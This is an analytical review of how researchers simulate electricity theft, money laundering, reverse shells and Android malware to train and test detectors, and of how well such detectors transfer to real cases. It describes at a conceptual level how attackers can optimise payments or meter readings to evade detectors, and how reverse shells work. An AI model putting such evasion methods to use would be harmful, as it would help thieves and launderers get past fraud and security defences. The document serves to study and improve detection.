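Nabil and colleagues applied all six formulas to 107,200 days of readings from 200 Irish customers. They drew the fractions at random between 0.1 and 0.8, so a simulated thief using fixed reduction hides between 20% and 90% of consumption. Each period of zero readings lasted at least four hours. This produced 643,200 days of simulated theft, six for each honest day.

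To balance the two classes, Nabil and colleagues then generated artificial honest days with a method related to SMOTE. About five in six of the "honest" days in the final dataset are artificial. They balanced the data before splitting them into training and test sets, so they measured their false-positive rate mostly on artificial days.

Their best three detectors found 92.5% to 93.4% of the stolen days, with false-positive rates of 5.0% to 6.9%. For Jokar's detector, they quote a detection rate of 94% and a false-positive rate of 11%. These detection rates pool the six formulas, so a detector could score 93% while finding every theft made by five formulas and only 58% of those made by the sixth. If a supplier's customers mostly used the sixth method, the pooled rate would greatly overstate how much of their theft the detector would find.

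### Which thefts escape which detectors

Zheng and colleagues report results separately for each type of theft. They took 30 days of readings from 391 small and medium-sized businesses in the Irish data and divided the businesses into ten areas, each with a secure meter that measured its total supply. In each area they chose five businesses as thieves and altered the readings for half of their days.

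They compared two kinds of detector. The first subtracts customers' reported consumption from the area's total supply to get the missing energy, then looks for customers whose readings rise and fall with it. The second divides each day's readings by that day's highest and looks for days with an unusual pattern. They also combined the two by averaging each customer's rank on both. The table gives the AUROC for the four of Jokar's formulas they tested and for a mixture that includes two other types of theft.

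| Theft | Correlation with missing energy | Unusual shape | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reduction | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Random reduction | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Zero readings for a period | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Random share of the average | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mixture | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The arithmetic of the formulas explains most of this pattern. If a thief reports a fraction a of the true reading x, the missing energy is x − ax, which equals (1 − a)/a times the reported reading. The missing energy is therefore exactly proportional to what the thief reports, although other thieves in the area make the match less exact. The shape detector can do no better than guess, because dividing by the day's highest reading cancels the fraction and gives the same curve as the true readings would.

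When the thief reports a random share of the average, the readings are noise unrelated to what the thief used. The noise has an unusual shape, so the second detector finds it easily. The first detector does worse than chance, ranking honest businesses as more suspicious than thieves. This is probably because the stolen power follows working hours, as the honest neighbours' consumption does.

The combined detector did best on the mixture, but on two formulas, fixed reduction and a random share of the average, it did worse than the better of the two individual detectors. A supplier that knew how its customers cheated would be better off with one detector. Suppliers rarely know this, though, and the combined detector's score on the mixture depends on how often the researchers used each formula.

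*A Novel DDPM-based Ensemble Approach for Energy Theft Detection in Smart Grids* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested the plain average and the reversed day, which Zheng and colleagues did not test. Its detectors learn only from honest readings. A reconstruction detector compresses a day's readings, rebuilds them and flags the day if the copy differs too much from the original. A forecasting detector predicts the next day's readings and flags the day if the actual readings differ too much from the prediction. The table shows the percentage of thefts each detector found for two customers, with the false-positive rate capped at 5%.

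| Theft | Customer 1: reconstruction | Customer 1: forecasting | Customer 1: both | Customer 3: reconstruction | Customer 3: forecasting | Customer 3: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reduction | 94 | 65 | 98 | 71 | 8 | 62 |
| Random reduction | 95 | 68 | 98 | 75 | 18 | 67 |
| Zero readings for a period | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 2 | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Random share of the average | 2 | 100 | 99 | 78 | 100 | 100 |
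| Reversed day | 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The forecasting detector ignores the overall level and compares only the shape of the curve, so it has trouble detecting reductions, as Zheng and colleagues' shape detector did with the fixed reduction. Which attacks go undetected also depends on the customer. The reconstruction detector missed almost every average day for customer 1 but found 81% of them for customer 3. Each customer's test data covered only about 12 days, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The 78% for customer 3 is also suspect because it falls to 71% when the limit on false positives rises to 10%, which should not happen if the detector is unchanged.

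When Yuan and colleagues extended the test to 278 customers, the forecasting detector's AUROC against the plain-average attack averaged 0.98 but was only 0.05 for the customer on whom it did worst. A high average can therefore hide a household that could steal with little risk.

The four earlier detectors also failed to catch plain averages in a simulated dataset, where none scored above 0.06 for two customers with irregular consumption. A flat line is presumably easier to reconstruct or predict than an honest day full of spikes, so the honest days looked more suspicious. Yuan and colleagues' own reconstruction and forecasting detectors both scored 1.00 here. But a rule that flags any day of identical readings would also score 1.00, since almost no real household has such a day. A detector trained on this formula may learn that rule and miss a thief who varies the readings slightly.

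### How the settings change the difficulty

Yuan and colleagues made their simulated thefts harder to detect than those in earlier work, because with the usual settings both their own detectors and the older ones scored almost perfectly. They set fixed reduction to hide only 20% of consumption, and random reduction to hide between 10% and 30%. A detector can score well or badly on the same formula, depending on how much consumption the researcher chooses to hide.

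Collier and Guha applied six similar formulas to hourly readings from Spanish households and used a small neural network as the detector. They varied the number of thieves and how persistent they were. Each thief tampered with a random selection of hours, either 10% to 95% of them or only 10% to 20%. Collier and Guha do not report results separately for each formula.

| Share of customers who steal | Hours altered | Thefts found | Alarms that were correct |
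|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10–95% | 58% | 86% |
| 40% | 10–20% | 40% | 77% |
| 5% | 10–95% | 58% | 31% |
| 5% | 10–20% | 40% | 23% |

Less persistent thieves were harder to find. Reducing the number of thieves barely changed the detection rate but made most of the alarms false, as expected with a lower base rate. Collier and Guha then ran the detector only when an area's supply exceeded its customers' reported consumption by more than a set margin. With 5% of customers stealing, this raised the share of correct alarms to 42% for the more persistent thieves and 32% for the less persistent ones.

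These results are far below those of Nabil and colleagues, but the data, detectors and settings all differ, so the gap does not show which detector is better. Collier and Guha's thieves also behave strangely, since someone who alters one hour in seven at random, regardless of the price, gives up most of the possible savings.

### Confirmed theft in China

The State Grid Corporation of China has released real data on electricity theft. Finardi and colleagues describe records of 42,372 customers from January 2014 to October 2016, of whom 3,615, or about 8.5%, were thieves. The other 38,757 count as normal, though some may have stolen undetected.

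Each customer in the data has a single label for the whole 34 months, so the data cannot show when real thefts began or how long they lasted. Researchers who use formulas have to choose the timing themselves. Nabil and colleagues judged each day separately, so their simulated thefts have no beginning. Zheng and colleagues altered 15 days out of 30, and Collier and Guha chose hours at random. A real theft presumably starts on the day someone alters the meter and continues until an inspection. A sudden, lasting drop in recorded use would then be a useful clue, but only if the supplier has readings from before the theft. Otherwise, a detector trained on one customer's history may learn the altered readings as normal, a problem that Nabil and colleagues also raise.

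The State Grid data also provide little information about the shape of consumption within a day, because they contain only one total per day. The six formulas are much harder to tell apart in daily totals. Replacing every reading with the day's average or reversing the order of the readings leaves the total unchanged. Random reduction and a random share of the average both lower the total to roughly 45% of its true value, because the random fractions average out over 48 readings. These records can't show whether any of the 3,615 thieves moved their consumption to cheaper hours.

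Finardi and colleagues found that consumption on different weekdays was more strongly correlated among thieves than among normal customers, which they interpret as a sign that thieves behave alike. However, most of the extreme readings came from normal customers, and those readings may have affected the correlations.

Zheng and colleagues describe a real theft in Shenzhen in which the missing energy closely followed the suspect's reported consumption, as it would under fixed reduction. They chose the case to illustrate their method, so it shows that such thieves exist but not how common they are.

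### The missing transfer test

The most direct way to judge the formulas is to train a detector on them and test it on confirmed thieves. None of these studies did this, and such a test is hard to find elsewhere in the literature. It is therefore unknown how well detectors trained only on formulas find real thieves.

Detectors trained on the real labels give some idea of the difficulty. Finardi and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.926 on the State Grid data, compared with about 0.79 for an earlier neural network. Part of the improvement came from marking the missing readings, about a quarter of the total, in the detector's input. These gaps may be a sign of tampering that the formulas do not imitate. They may also reflect how the company kept its records, in which case the real data contain an artefact too.

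*Detection Method for Three-Phase Electricity Theft Based on Multi-Dimensional Feature Extraction* (2024) comes closer to a comparison but tests its detector on real and invented thefts together. The researchers added 18,000 formula-made thefts to the State Grid data before dividing it into training and test sets. The detector found 96.55% of thefts, with a false-positive rate of 2.55%. If the researchers kept all 3,615 confirmed thieves, about five in six thefts were invented, and the detection rate for the real ones could be as low as 79%.

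A proper test would apply the formulas to data from normal State Grid customers, train one detector on the result and another on real labels, and compare them on confirmed thieves that neither had seen. This could show whether training on the formulas helps a detector recognize real theft. It could not assess the two formulas that report the average or reverse the day, because their effects are invisible in daily totals.

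### Why researchers keep using the formulas

The formulas are easy to apply, and their labels are exact. The researcher also has the true reading behind each falsified one, and so can calculate how much the thief saved. A supplier often cannot do this for a confirmed theft, because the meter never recorded what the customer really used.

A formula may also imitate an electricity thief more closely than a script imitates a dishonest employee. Zheng and colleagues cite reports from the United States and China of organised groups that spread tools for tampering with smart meters. A meter altered to record half of the current would lower its readings by exactly the same proportion every day, without any further decision by the thief.

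Formulas can also represent thefts that nobody has caught. Households with solar panels can cheat by exaggerating how much electricity they sell to the grid. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Energy Guardian*, found no public data on this kind of theft, so they simulated it by multiplying honest generation by a fixed or random factor between 1.1 and 1.8. Their detector classified 94.6% of days correctly, but the honest readings were also synthetic, so the test involved no real customers. The larger factors could push a sunny day's output beyond what the panels can produce, which a supplier could check without machine learning.

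Some researchers, including Yuan and colleagues, train on honest readings alone and use the formulas only for testing. *Efficient and Accurate Zero-Day Electricity Theft Detection from Smart Meter Sensor Data*, a 2025 study of 40 Irish homes, takes the same approach. An unrealistic formula then cannot distort the detector's training, though it can still make the test score misleading.

Finardi and colleagues warn that synthetic thefts may introduce bias or misrepresent real situations. None of the six formulas imitates a household that wires only its heating around the meter, removing one appliance's consumption. With the usual settings, no thief using fixed reduction hides less than 20% of its consumption, and none increases the theft slowly enough to resemble a family that is gradually using less. *Smart Grid Security* always places its zero readings in the same few evening hours, so a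 detector could learn to check those hours and miss the same theft in the afternoon.

The formulas also represent a thief who knows nothing about the detector. But Li and colleagues showed that thieves who optimise their readings against a substitute detector can report extremely low consumption and still be classified as honest.

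## Money laundering: an attacker trained against the detector

Each of the six electricity formulas fixes the thief's method in advance. Money launderers have many more methods to choose from, and some researchers use a program to look for them. The researchers specify the launderer's goal and the detection rules in force, and the program searches for payments that achieve the goal without triggering the rules. Pereira, Bono and colleagues (2023) did this with a generative adversarial network in *The GANfather*. Most of them worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

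Laundering disguises the origin of criminal money. It has three stages: placement brings the money into the financial system, layering moves it around until its source is hard to trace, and integration spends or invests it. Pereira and colleagues simulated layering, in which criminals pass large sums through "mule" accounts.

### Why laundering labels are scarce and late

Banks monitor payments mostly with simple rules. When a rule raises an alert, a bank officer investigates and either dismisses it or reports it to the authorities, as Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023) explain in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*. They cite research finding that 95% to 98% of alerts can be false. An investigation can take months, so even the labels a bank does obtain arrive late.

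A report to the authorities is also much weaker evidence than a conviction. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025), who built the simulator *AMLgentex* with staff of the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, note that such reports often contain unverified or subjective suspicions. Each bank sees only its own part of the payment network. Launderers who trigger no rule usually get no label, and they may be the majority. *Simulating and classifying behavior in adversarial environments based on action-state traces* (2020) cites a Europol estimate that authorities in Europe recover less than 1% of criminal money.

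Banks rarely share even these labels, because payment records can reveal a customer's religion, politics or sexuality. Most methods therefore combine real ordinary transactions with laundering that researchers have added, according to *Enhancing Anti-Money Laundering Efforts with Network-Based Algorithms* (2024), a study of data from the Dutch bank Rabobank.

### From a goal to a loss function

Pereira and colleagues' generator turns random numbers into a small payment network. Its output is a table with three dimensions (sender, receiver and time period), where each entry is the total one account sent to another in that period. Money moves from source accounts through mule accounts to destination accounts. The network can be small because experts the team consulted said that up to 95% of laundering investigations involve no more than five accounts.

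Training adjusts the generator to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing:

L(G) = α L_Obj + β L_GAN + γ L_Alert

The first term falls as the generator moves more money, the second as its payments become harder to tell from real ones, and the third as they come further from triggering the existing rules. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each term counts. The money term is

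L_Obj = −E[√(money in × money out)]

where E is the average over generated examples. An account that receives 100 dollars and sends on 100 scores 100 before the minus sign. One that receives 190 and sends on 10 scores only about 44, although the two amounts have the same sum, and one that keeps everything scores zero. The formula describes an efficient mule account. It leaves out other things a launderer might want, such as low fees, few accomplices or a plausible explanation for the money.

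The rules covered five suspicious patterns, including sudden changes in behaviour and rapid movements of funds. A rule's output is only yes or no, but training the generator requires a signal that shows which small changes would bring it closer to passing. Pereira and colleagues therefore built a neural network that copies the rules' logic, with weights set by hand, and used its graded output for the third term.

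The discriminator, the network trained to tell generated payments from real ones, becomes the new detector. Because the money term pulls the generator away from ordinary behaviour, the discriminator can stay accurate instead of falling to chance. Training it requires no labelled launderers, because Pereira and colleagues treat all real accounts as legitimate, on the assumption that nearly all of them are.

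They illustrate the pull with a single feature, such as the amount moved. If its average among real accounts is μ_d, the generator's average settles at

μ_g = μ_d + kα/(1 − α)

where k depends on how widely both sets of values vary, α is the weight on the malicious goal and 1 − α the weight on imitation. At α = 0 the launderer looks like everyone else, and as α approaches 1 its behaviour becomes ever more extreme. The researcher thus decides how greedy the launderer is, and without known launderers there is nothing to check that choice against. The formula itself is only a rough guide. Its derivation treats a mixture of two normal distributions as if it were normal too, which removes the upper limit on the penalty for looking unusual. With the limit in place, a launderer who moved enough money could always outweigh the penalty.

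### What the new detector found

The training data were about 200,000 confidential real transactions among 100,000 accounts over ten months. In the July 2023 preprint, the synthetic launderers moved up to 350,000 dollars through five accounts without triggering the rules. The corresponding maximum in the real data was about 9,000 dollars. The synthetic launderers made payments of ordinary size, but many more of them.

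Such busy accounts stand out in data with only two transactions per account. Most of the discriminators distinguished synthetic launderers from real customers with 100% accuracy, even when the launderers came from a generator they had not trained against.

The more informative test used real labels. Pereira and colleagues trained a new detector on the output of several generators and ran it on 5,000 real accounts, 184 of them labelled suspicious. They set the detector's threshold so that it raised as many alerts as the rules did. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

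| Detector | Alerts | Suspicious accounts found | Detection rate | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 69 | 25 | 13.6% | 36.2% |
| New detector | 69 | 34 | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Either one | 128 | 54 | 29.3% | 42.2% |

The detector was trained on invented launderers, but it found real suspects. Of the 69 accounts it flagged, 34 were suspicious, while a random pick of 69 would have found two or three. The detector found nine more suspicious accounts than the rules did, but a difference that small could be chance. The stronger result is that only five suspicious accounts were found by both. The detector added 29 that the rules had missed, and about half of its extra alerts were correct. Together they still missed 130 of the 184 suspicious accounts.

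The invented goal's contribution is harder to judge. Pereira and colleagues attribute the small overlap to the penalty for triggering the rules, but they report no real-label results for a detector trained without that penalty. They also don't compare their detector with one that only flags unusual accounts, or with a ranking of accounts by the money formula. They anticipate the objection that the formula could be used to rank accounts directly, and answer that a bank often sees only part of a laundering scheme, whereas the formula can cover payments across several banks. That is a good reason to train a detector on partial views, but it doesn't show that their detector beat the simple ranking on these 5,000 accounts. The preprint also doesn't explain who labelled the accounts or on what evidence.

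### Fake profiles in a film recommender

Pereira and colleagues repeated the experiment with attackers who want a recommender system to promote a particular film. They used MovieLens, a public dataset with ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. The system predicts a user's rating of a film from the ratings of similar users, so an attacker can influence it by adding fake users.

The new objective adds up, over all users i and films j, the amount by which the predicted rating of film j exceeds that of the target film t:

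L_Obj = Σ max(0, P_ij − P_it)

Here P is a predicted rating. The sum is zero only if, for every user, no film has a higher predicted rating than the target. The third term of the loss does not apply because there was no existing alert system.

Thirty fake users put the target film in the top ten recommendations of 225 real users, and 120 fake users put it there for 428. The most successful of four simpler attacks, which gave the target five stars and rated about 90 well-liked films at random, put it in the top ten for seven real users with 120 fake users.

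Detection was less reliable than in the laundering experiment. Most discriminators scored an AUROC of about 0.75 on a mixture of attacks from several generators, apparently because each had adapted to the generator it was trained against. After retraining on a mixture of attacks, a discriminator scored above 0.99. Pereira and colleagues do not report keeping any generator out of that training mixture, so the improvement may not extend to a new one. They also had no fake profiles from real attackers to test on.

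### The circularity argument

A detector is trained until it catches its generator's output, so the perfect scores in the laundering experiment are little evidence that the detector would catch real launderers. Testing against other generators helps only slightly, because they differed in their training settings but shared the same goal, data format and rules. In the film experiment, changing the generator lowered the score even though the goal stayed the same.

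Some of the success may also come from artefacts that the payment generator leaves in its data. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential Training of GANs Against GAN-Classifiers Reveals Correlated "Knowledge Gaps"*, point out that a classifier can recognise images from a finished generator only because the generator leaves artefacts that real images lack.

Even without artefacts, a launderer with other aims or constraints could look quite different. Östman and colleagues simulate criminals who receive cash that the bank never sees and spend it on everyday purchases. Their bank balance meanwhile sits idle, which may give the bank a weak sign of laundering. Pereira and colleagues' objective doesn't reward idle accounts, so training doesn't encourage their generator to produce them. It also does little to encourage the pattern of a patient launderer, who spreads the money over hundreds of accounts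 and moves very little through each.

Circular tests are common in this field. *Simulating and classifying behavior in adversarial environments based on action-state traces* reported in 2020 that most papers used their own simulators and data. *AMLNet* (2025), which builds a generator and a detector together, tests the detector on the generated transactions and calls this established practice.

A good defense of the generator is that the existing rules were not trained on its output. If 350,000 dollars can pass through five accounts without an alert, the rules have a gap, whether or not a criminal has ever used it. The bank can confirm this by running the synthetic payments through the actual rules instead of the neural copy. The gap's importance depends on whether criminals could control such accounts and how many honest customers a new rule would flag. The 29 suspicious accounts that only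 the new detector found suggest that real launderers may use such gaps, but these accounts come from a single dataset and were never confirmed to belong to launderers.

### Learned launderers since 2023

*TransXion* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to disguise laundering networks that the paper describes as real. The agent can insert intermediaries, merge accounts, split payments among several recipients, or change amounts and times. An existing detector, the monitor, scores each altered network, and the agent learns which edits make the laundering harder to detect.

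To isolate the effect of these edits, Chen and colleagues applied them to AMLWorld, an older synthetic dataset. They measured average precision, which summarises how many alarms are correct as a detector lowers its threshold to find more laundering. The score for Multi-GIN, a neural network that analyses payment networks, fell from 0.64 to 0.51. It fell further, to 0.43, when the monitor was a different kind of detector, based on decision trees. The disguises therefore did more than exploit one detector's quirks, which answers part of the circularity argument. Edits made by a language model without feedback from a monitor were less dependable, and they made the laundering easier for XGBoost, a tree-based detector, to find.

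Chen and colleagues also built a new dataset of about three million transactions, on which network-based detectors had lower average precision than on three older datasets. They take this as evidence that the new dataset is harder and more realistic. Low scores can be evidence of difficulty but not of realism, and they can also result from a badly trained detector. On the new data, the tree-based detector LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing, while the similar XGBoost scored 0.79. Such a large difference suggests a problem with how LightGBM was trained.

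In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) give the attacker complete knowledge of the detector. The attacker may redirect a limited number of payments to new recipients, and is penalized for changing how often money returns to its sender directly or through one intermediary. These attacks reduced detection much more than untrained changes did, and training on them made the detectors more robust. Heijmans and colleagues call this a worst case, since real criminals may lack such knowledge and control. The attacker's goal is also incomplete because it rewards the detector's mistakes but, as stated, does not require the money to reach the launderer, so a redirected payment could evade detection and leave the proceeds with a stranger.

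### Tests on real bank alerts

Jensen and colleagues ran a rare test of synthetic laundering data against a bank's own records. They fitted a statistical model to 20,000 real alerts from the Danish bank Spar Nord and used it to generate 20,000 synthetic alerts with more than 16 million transactions. They then trained six detectors on alerts from 2020 to predict which ones bank officers had reported to the authorities. The table gives the detectors' AUROC on real alerts from 2021.

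| Detector | Trained on synthetic alerts | Trained on real alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Neural network | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Random forest | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| LightGBM | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Every detector did worse when trained on synthetic data, and the decision tree was barely better than guessing. The comparison even favoured the synthetic data, because Jensen and colleagues had fitted their statistical model to alerts from both years, including the test alerts.

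They conclude that performance on the synthetic data transfers to the real world. This holds for choosing a detector, since the six trained on synthetic alerts ranked in the same order on synthetic and real tests. A bank that picked the top-ranked one, logistic regression, and retrained it on its own data would come within 0.01 of the best AUROC. It would fall much further below the best if it used the synthetic-trained version without retraining.

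The statistical model behind this dataset imitates alerts that a bank had already investigated, so no one invented an attacker's goal for it. Launderers who never triggered an alert are missing from both the training and the test data. The results therefore can't show how well a detector trained on an invented launderer would find customers the rules overlook, which Pereira and colleagues tried to measure.

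It is hard to find studies published in 2025 or 2026 that train models on simulated laundering and then test them on real bank alerts or confirmed cases. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) relies mainly on synthetic data, including Jensen and colleagues' dataset, because real bank data are rarely public. *Hybrid Data can Enhance the Utility of Synthetic Data* (2025) adds real information to synthetic transactions, but that information is public statistics about countries.

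*Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how a project by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority turned anonymised real banking records into a synthetic dataset containing laundering patterns defined by experts. The patterns include payments kept below reporting thresholds and money that returns to its starting point through intermediaries. The project offered the dataset to firms for testing their detectors.

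Gosland and colleagues warn that the data contain only known techniques, and that firms may learn to detect the planted patterns without getting better at finding others. In some cases the researchers could not tell whether a pattern came from the planted laundering, the privacy protection or the interaction of the two. Standard detectors found some planted schemes easily and others with difficulty, as the project intended. The report does not compare this range of difficulty with that of confirmed laundering, so a firm that finds the hardest planted schemes still doesn't know how well it would detect real ones.

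## Malicious commands and malware: synthetic training data tested on real attacks

Large companies log the commands that run on their machines and investigate the suspicious ones. A security team can therefore train a detector on invented attacks and test it on attacks that its own analysts have confirmed. Momeni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for reverse shells at Google in *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security*, and their results are some of the best evidence that such training can work.

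A shell is a program that runs typed commands. In a reverse shell, a compromised machine connects to the attacker's machine and lets the attacker run commands remotely through a shell. The connection starts inside the company's network, so it can look like ordinary outgoing traffic. Attackers usually build reverse shells from programs that are already installed, which is called living off the land. Harmless commands can look very similar. An administrator checking whether a port is open may use the same program and system features, but without attaching a shell to the connection.

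Attackers use a reverse shell as a means to a further goal. A spy and an extortionist could use the same command, and a reverse-shell detector does not have to tell them apart.

### Filling in templates

Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells*, tried to get from a few known reverse shells to all possible ones. In simplified notation, their aim was

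S ≈ E, where sim(S, L) ≤ ε

Here E is the set of all possible attack variants, S is the synthetic set and L is a sample of harmless commands from the network. The first part means that the synthetic attacks should approximate every attack that could occur. Nobody can check this, because nobody has a complete list of attacks. The second part is meant to keep the synthetic attacks close to the network's normal commands, which makes sense only if sim measures difference rather than similarity. Trizna and colleagues checked this closeness informally by comparing vocabulary and command length.

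An expert first collects known reverse shells and turns them into templates by leaving blanks for the parts that vary, such as the network address, the port and the file names. A program then fills the blanks with values from known attacks or from the company's own harmless commands. Trizna and colleagues used this method to produce about 266,000 attacks for training, which they combined with a similar number of harmless commands recorded over two hours on a network of about 50,000 Linux machines. The harmless commands in the test set came from the same network a month later.

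The best detector found 99.94% of the test attacks, with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. The same type of detector found only about 7% when its training set contained a single plain example of each template. But Trizna and colleagues divided the templates between training and testing at random, so a template in the test set could differ by only one word from one in the training set.

The 2026 journal version, *Robust Large-Scale Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells via Data Synthesis*, corrected this by using test templates chosen by hand to differ from the training ones. They included several programs that none of the training attacks used. The journal version also lowered the permitted false-positive rate to one in a million. The best detector found 60% of the attacks on average over ten training runs. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the harder templates,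 because the 2024 version reports that this type of detector still found 97% at one in a million, while the 2026 version gives the same 97% for one in 100,000.

The average also combines very different detection rates. The detector found at least 98.5% of the reverse shells written in Python, PHP, Perl or Ruby, even though the test variants were new. It did worse on programs missing from the training data, such as awk and zsh. In a breakdown of about 30,000 test attacks, about a third contained traces of a scripting language, and the detection rate for the rest works out at roughly 50%. The whole test set contained more than 200,000 attacks, but they came from only 11 templates, each contributing about the same number. Replacing one easy template with a hard one could therefore lower the overall rate by about nine percentage points.

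The test set was too small to establish the reported false-positive rate of one in a million. It contained about 235,000 harmless commands, so even one false alarm would give a rate of four in a million. The reported rate must therefore mean that there were no false alarms, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 13 in a million. The network produces 12 million events a day. If the rate for distinct commands applied to all of them, a rate of one in a million would produce 12 false alarms a day, and 13 in a million would produce about 150.

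The training attacks also show signs of artefacts. They included more than 220,000 network addresses but only two port numbers, although a real attacker can choose from tens of thousands. The number 127 was one of the ten features that counted most towards a malicious verdict. Addresses that begin with 127 lead a machine back to itself, and Trizna and colleagues used one in their published examples so that nobody could set off an attack by accident. They describe 127 as a common part of a network address, but if many training attacks contained such addresses, the detector may have learned to recognise a safety precaution.

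Finally, Trizna and colleagues tested four detectors against attackers who disguise their commands without seeing the detector's scores. One set of disguises reduced the detection rate of two detectors to zero. Training on disguised commands restored most of the performance, though the researchers acknowledge that an unfamiliar disguise might still get through.

The harmless commands in these tests were real, but every attack came from the experts' templates, so the 60% measures how well the detector generalises from some of those templates to others.

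### A language model as the expert

Momeni and colleagues replaced the handwritten templates with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It worked within Simula, a framework for generating data without any starting examples. A security analyst gives short instructions, and the framework does the rest:

1. The model draws up a taxonomy of reverse shells, organised for instance by the program used. It proposes several versions of each level and merges them.
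2. A second model, the critic, looks for gaps. If the list of programs lacks one that attackers are known to use, the critic adds it.
3. For each example, the framework picks an entry from the taxonomy, has the model imagine several situations in which the technique might occur, and selects one at random. The model then writes a command to fit.
4. The critic is asked whether the command is a plausible example of its class, and then whether it is not. The framework discards the command if the two answers conflict.

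The framework builds harmless commands the same way, from a taxonomy of ordinary administrative work, so both classes come from the same generator. This removes one common source of artefacts. The framework produced 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless commands in about 20 minutes.

Momeni and colleagues then tested detectors on a year of real investigation tickets from Google's analysts. The malicious examples were verified incidents, and the harmless ones resembled them. Momeni and colleagues report that all labels were checked after the investigations. The table shows the best F1 score for each training set.

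| Training data | Malicious examples | Harmless examples | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 50 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Generated | 500 | 500 | 0.93 |
| Generated | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.95 |
| Compiled by a human expert | 70 | 3,500 | 0.88 |

A detector trained entirely on invented commands therefore did well on real ones, and it outperformed a detector trained on data that an expert had spent several days compiling. Momeni and colleagues credit the diversity of the generated data. Quantity probably mattered more, since the expert's 70 malicious examples gave a better result than 50 generated ones, but the language model can supply thousands more with almost no effort.

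The scores are somewhat inflated because they use whichever alarm threshold worked best on the test tickets. The tickets also include only attacks that had already been flagged. And a verified incident may not involve a criminal. One of the reverse shells Momeni and colleagues quote has "test-reverse-shell" in its name, which suggests someone was testing the company's defences. They do not say how many of the incidents were such tests.

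### Feedback after deployment

In use, a deliberately loose rule first selects any command with features that a reverse shell might have, and the trained detector then scores those commands. Analysts investigate the highest-scoring ones, and their verdicts go into the next day's training data. Each verdict's weight falls to zero over 180 days, so the detector keeps up with changes in the network.

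To measure the value of this feedback, Momeni and colleagues ran two versions on a year of distinct commands from Google's logs. One stayed fixed after its initial training. The other had already received 180 days of feedback and kept learning every day.

| Detector | Real reverse shells found | False alarms | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43 | 107 | 29% |
| Updated with feedback | 53 | 30 | 64% |

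The 43 reverse shells are the most direct evidence in this case that a detector trained on invented attacks can find real ones. The updated detector found all 43 and ten more, but its main benefit was cutting false alarms by almost three quarters. This makes sense if the language model could generate realistic reverse shells but not the commands Google's engineers normally type.

Neither count gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many reverse shells both versions missed. Momeni and colleagues do not explain how they confirmed the detections in this comparison. If they relied on tickets from the live system, which learns from feedback, the comparison would favour the updated version. Analysts would never have investigated a command that only the fixed version flagged. Momeni and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' verdicts can be wrong. An analyst may escalate a ticket for reasons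 unrelated to the command, or close it as a false alarm because of some other problem.

The live system covers tens of thousands of machines. The table shows how many items remain after each stage on an average day for the reverse-shell detector and two others built the same way. One detects well-known hacking tools and the other detects the misuse of legitimate system programs.

| Stage | Reverse shells | Hacking tools | Misuse of system programs |
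|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log events | 250 billion | 250 billion | 6 billion |
| After the loose rule | 70,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| After the trained detector | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tickets for analysts | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

One reverse-shell ticket every two days is a manageable workload, but that rate partly reflects a setting. The system chooses its threshold to produce a target number of tickets a day, so a poor detector could produce just as few. The share of tickets that turn out to be real attacks is more informative. Momeni and colleagues tracked this share for the latest 100 tickets from September 2023 to May 2025 and report a general improvement. They do not report how many attacks the loose rule discards before they reach the detector.

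### Android malware by family

Synthetic training data did much worse in Rollinson and Polatidis (2025), *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection*. The study covers three families of malicious apps. BankBot steals banking passwords by placing a fake screen over the real app, and Locker (also called SLocker) locks the phone for ransom. The third, Airpush/StopSMS, combines apps that secretly send text messages with an advertising library that hides its identity.

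Rollinson and Polatidis fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on real examples and used it to generate records, each describing an imaginary app by its permissions, its calls to the operating system and other features. The model did not write working malware. They then trained five standard detectors on real malware, synthetic malware or both, always with real harmless apps for comparison. The table gives the five detectors' average detection rate, calculated from the published results.

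| Family | Real only | Real plus synthetic | Synthetic only | Range for synthetic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankBot | 99.8% | 99.1% | 34.6% | 18–48% |
| Locker | 97.9% | 97.4% | 5.8% | 1–18% |
| Airpush/StopSMS | 97.0% | 96.9% | 71.7% | 61–79% |

The detectors trained only on synthetic malware had false-positive rates of 5% or less, but they missed most of the real BankBot apps and nearly all of the real Locker apps.

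The detectors failed in different ways on BankBot and Locker. On BankBot, one detector, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.98 but detected only 39% of the malware. It ranked almost all the real malware above the harmless apps, but its threshold was too high, and a few confirmed examples might have been enough to correct it. On Locker, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.74, and two other detectors scored below 0.4, which is worse than guessing. Changing the threshold would not have fixed those two.

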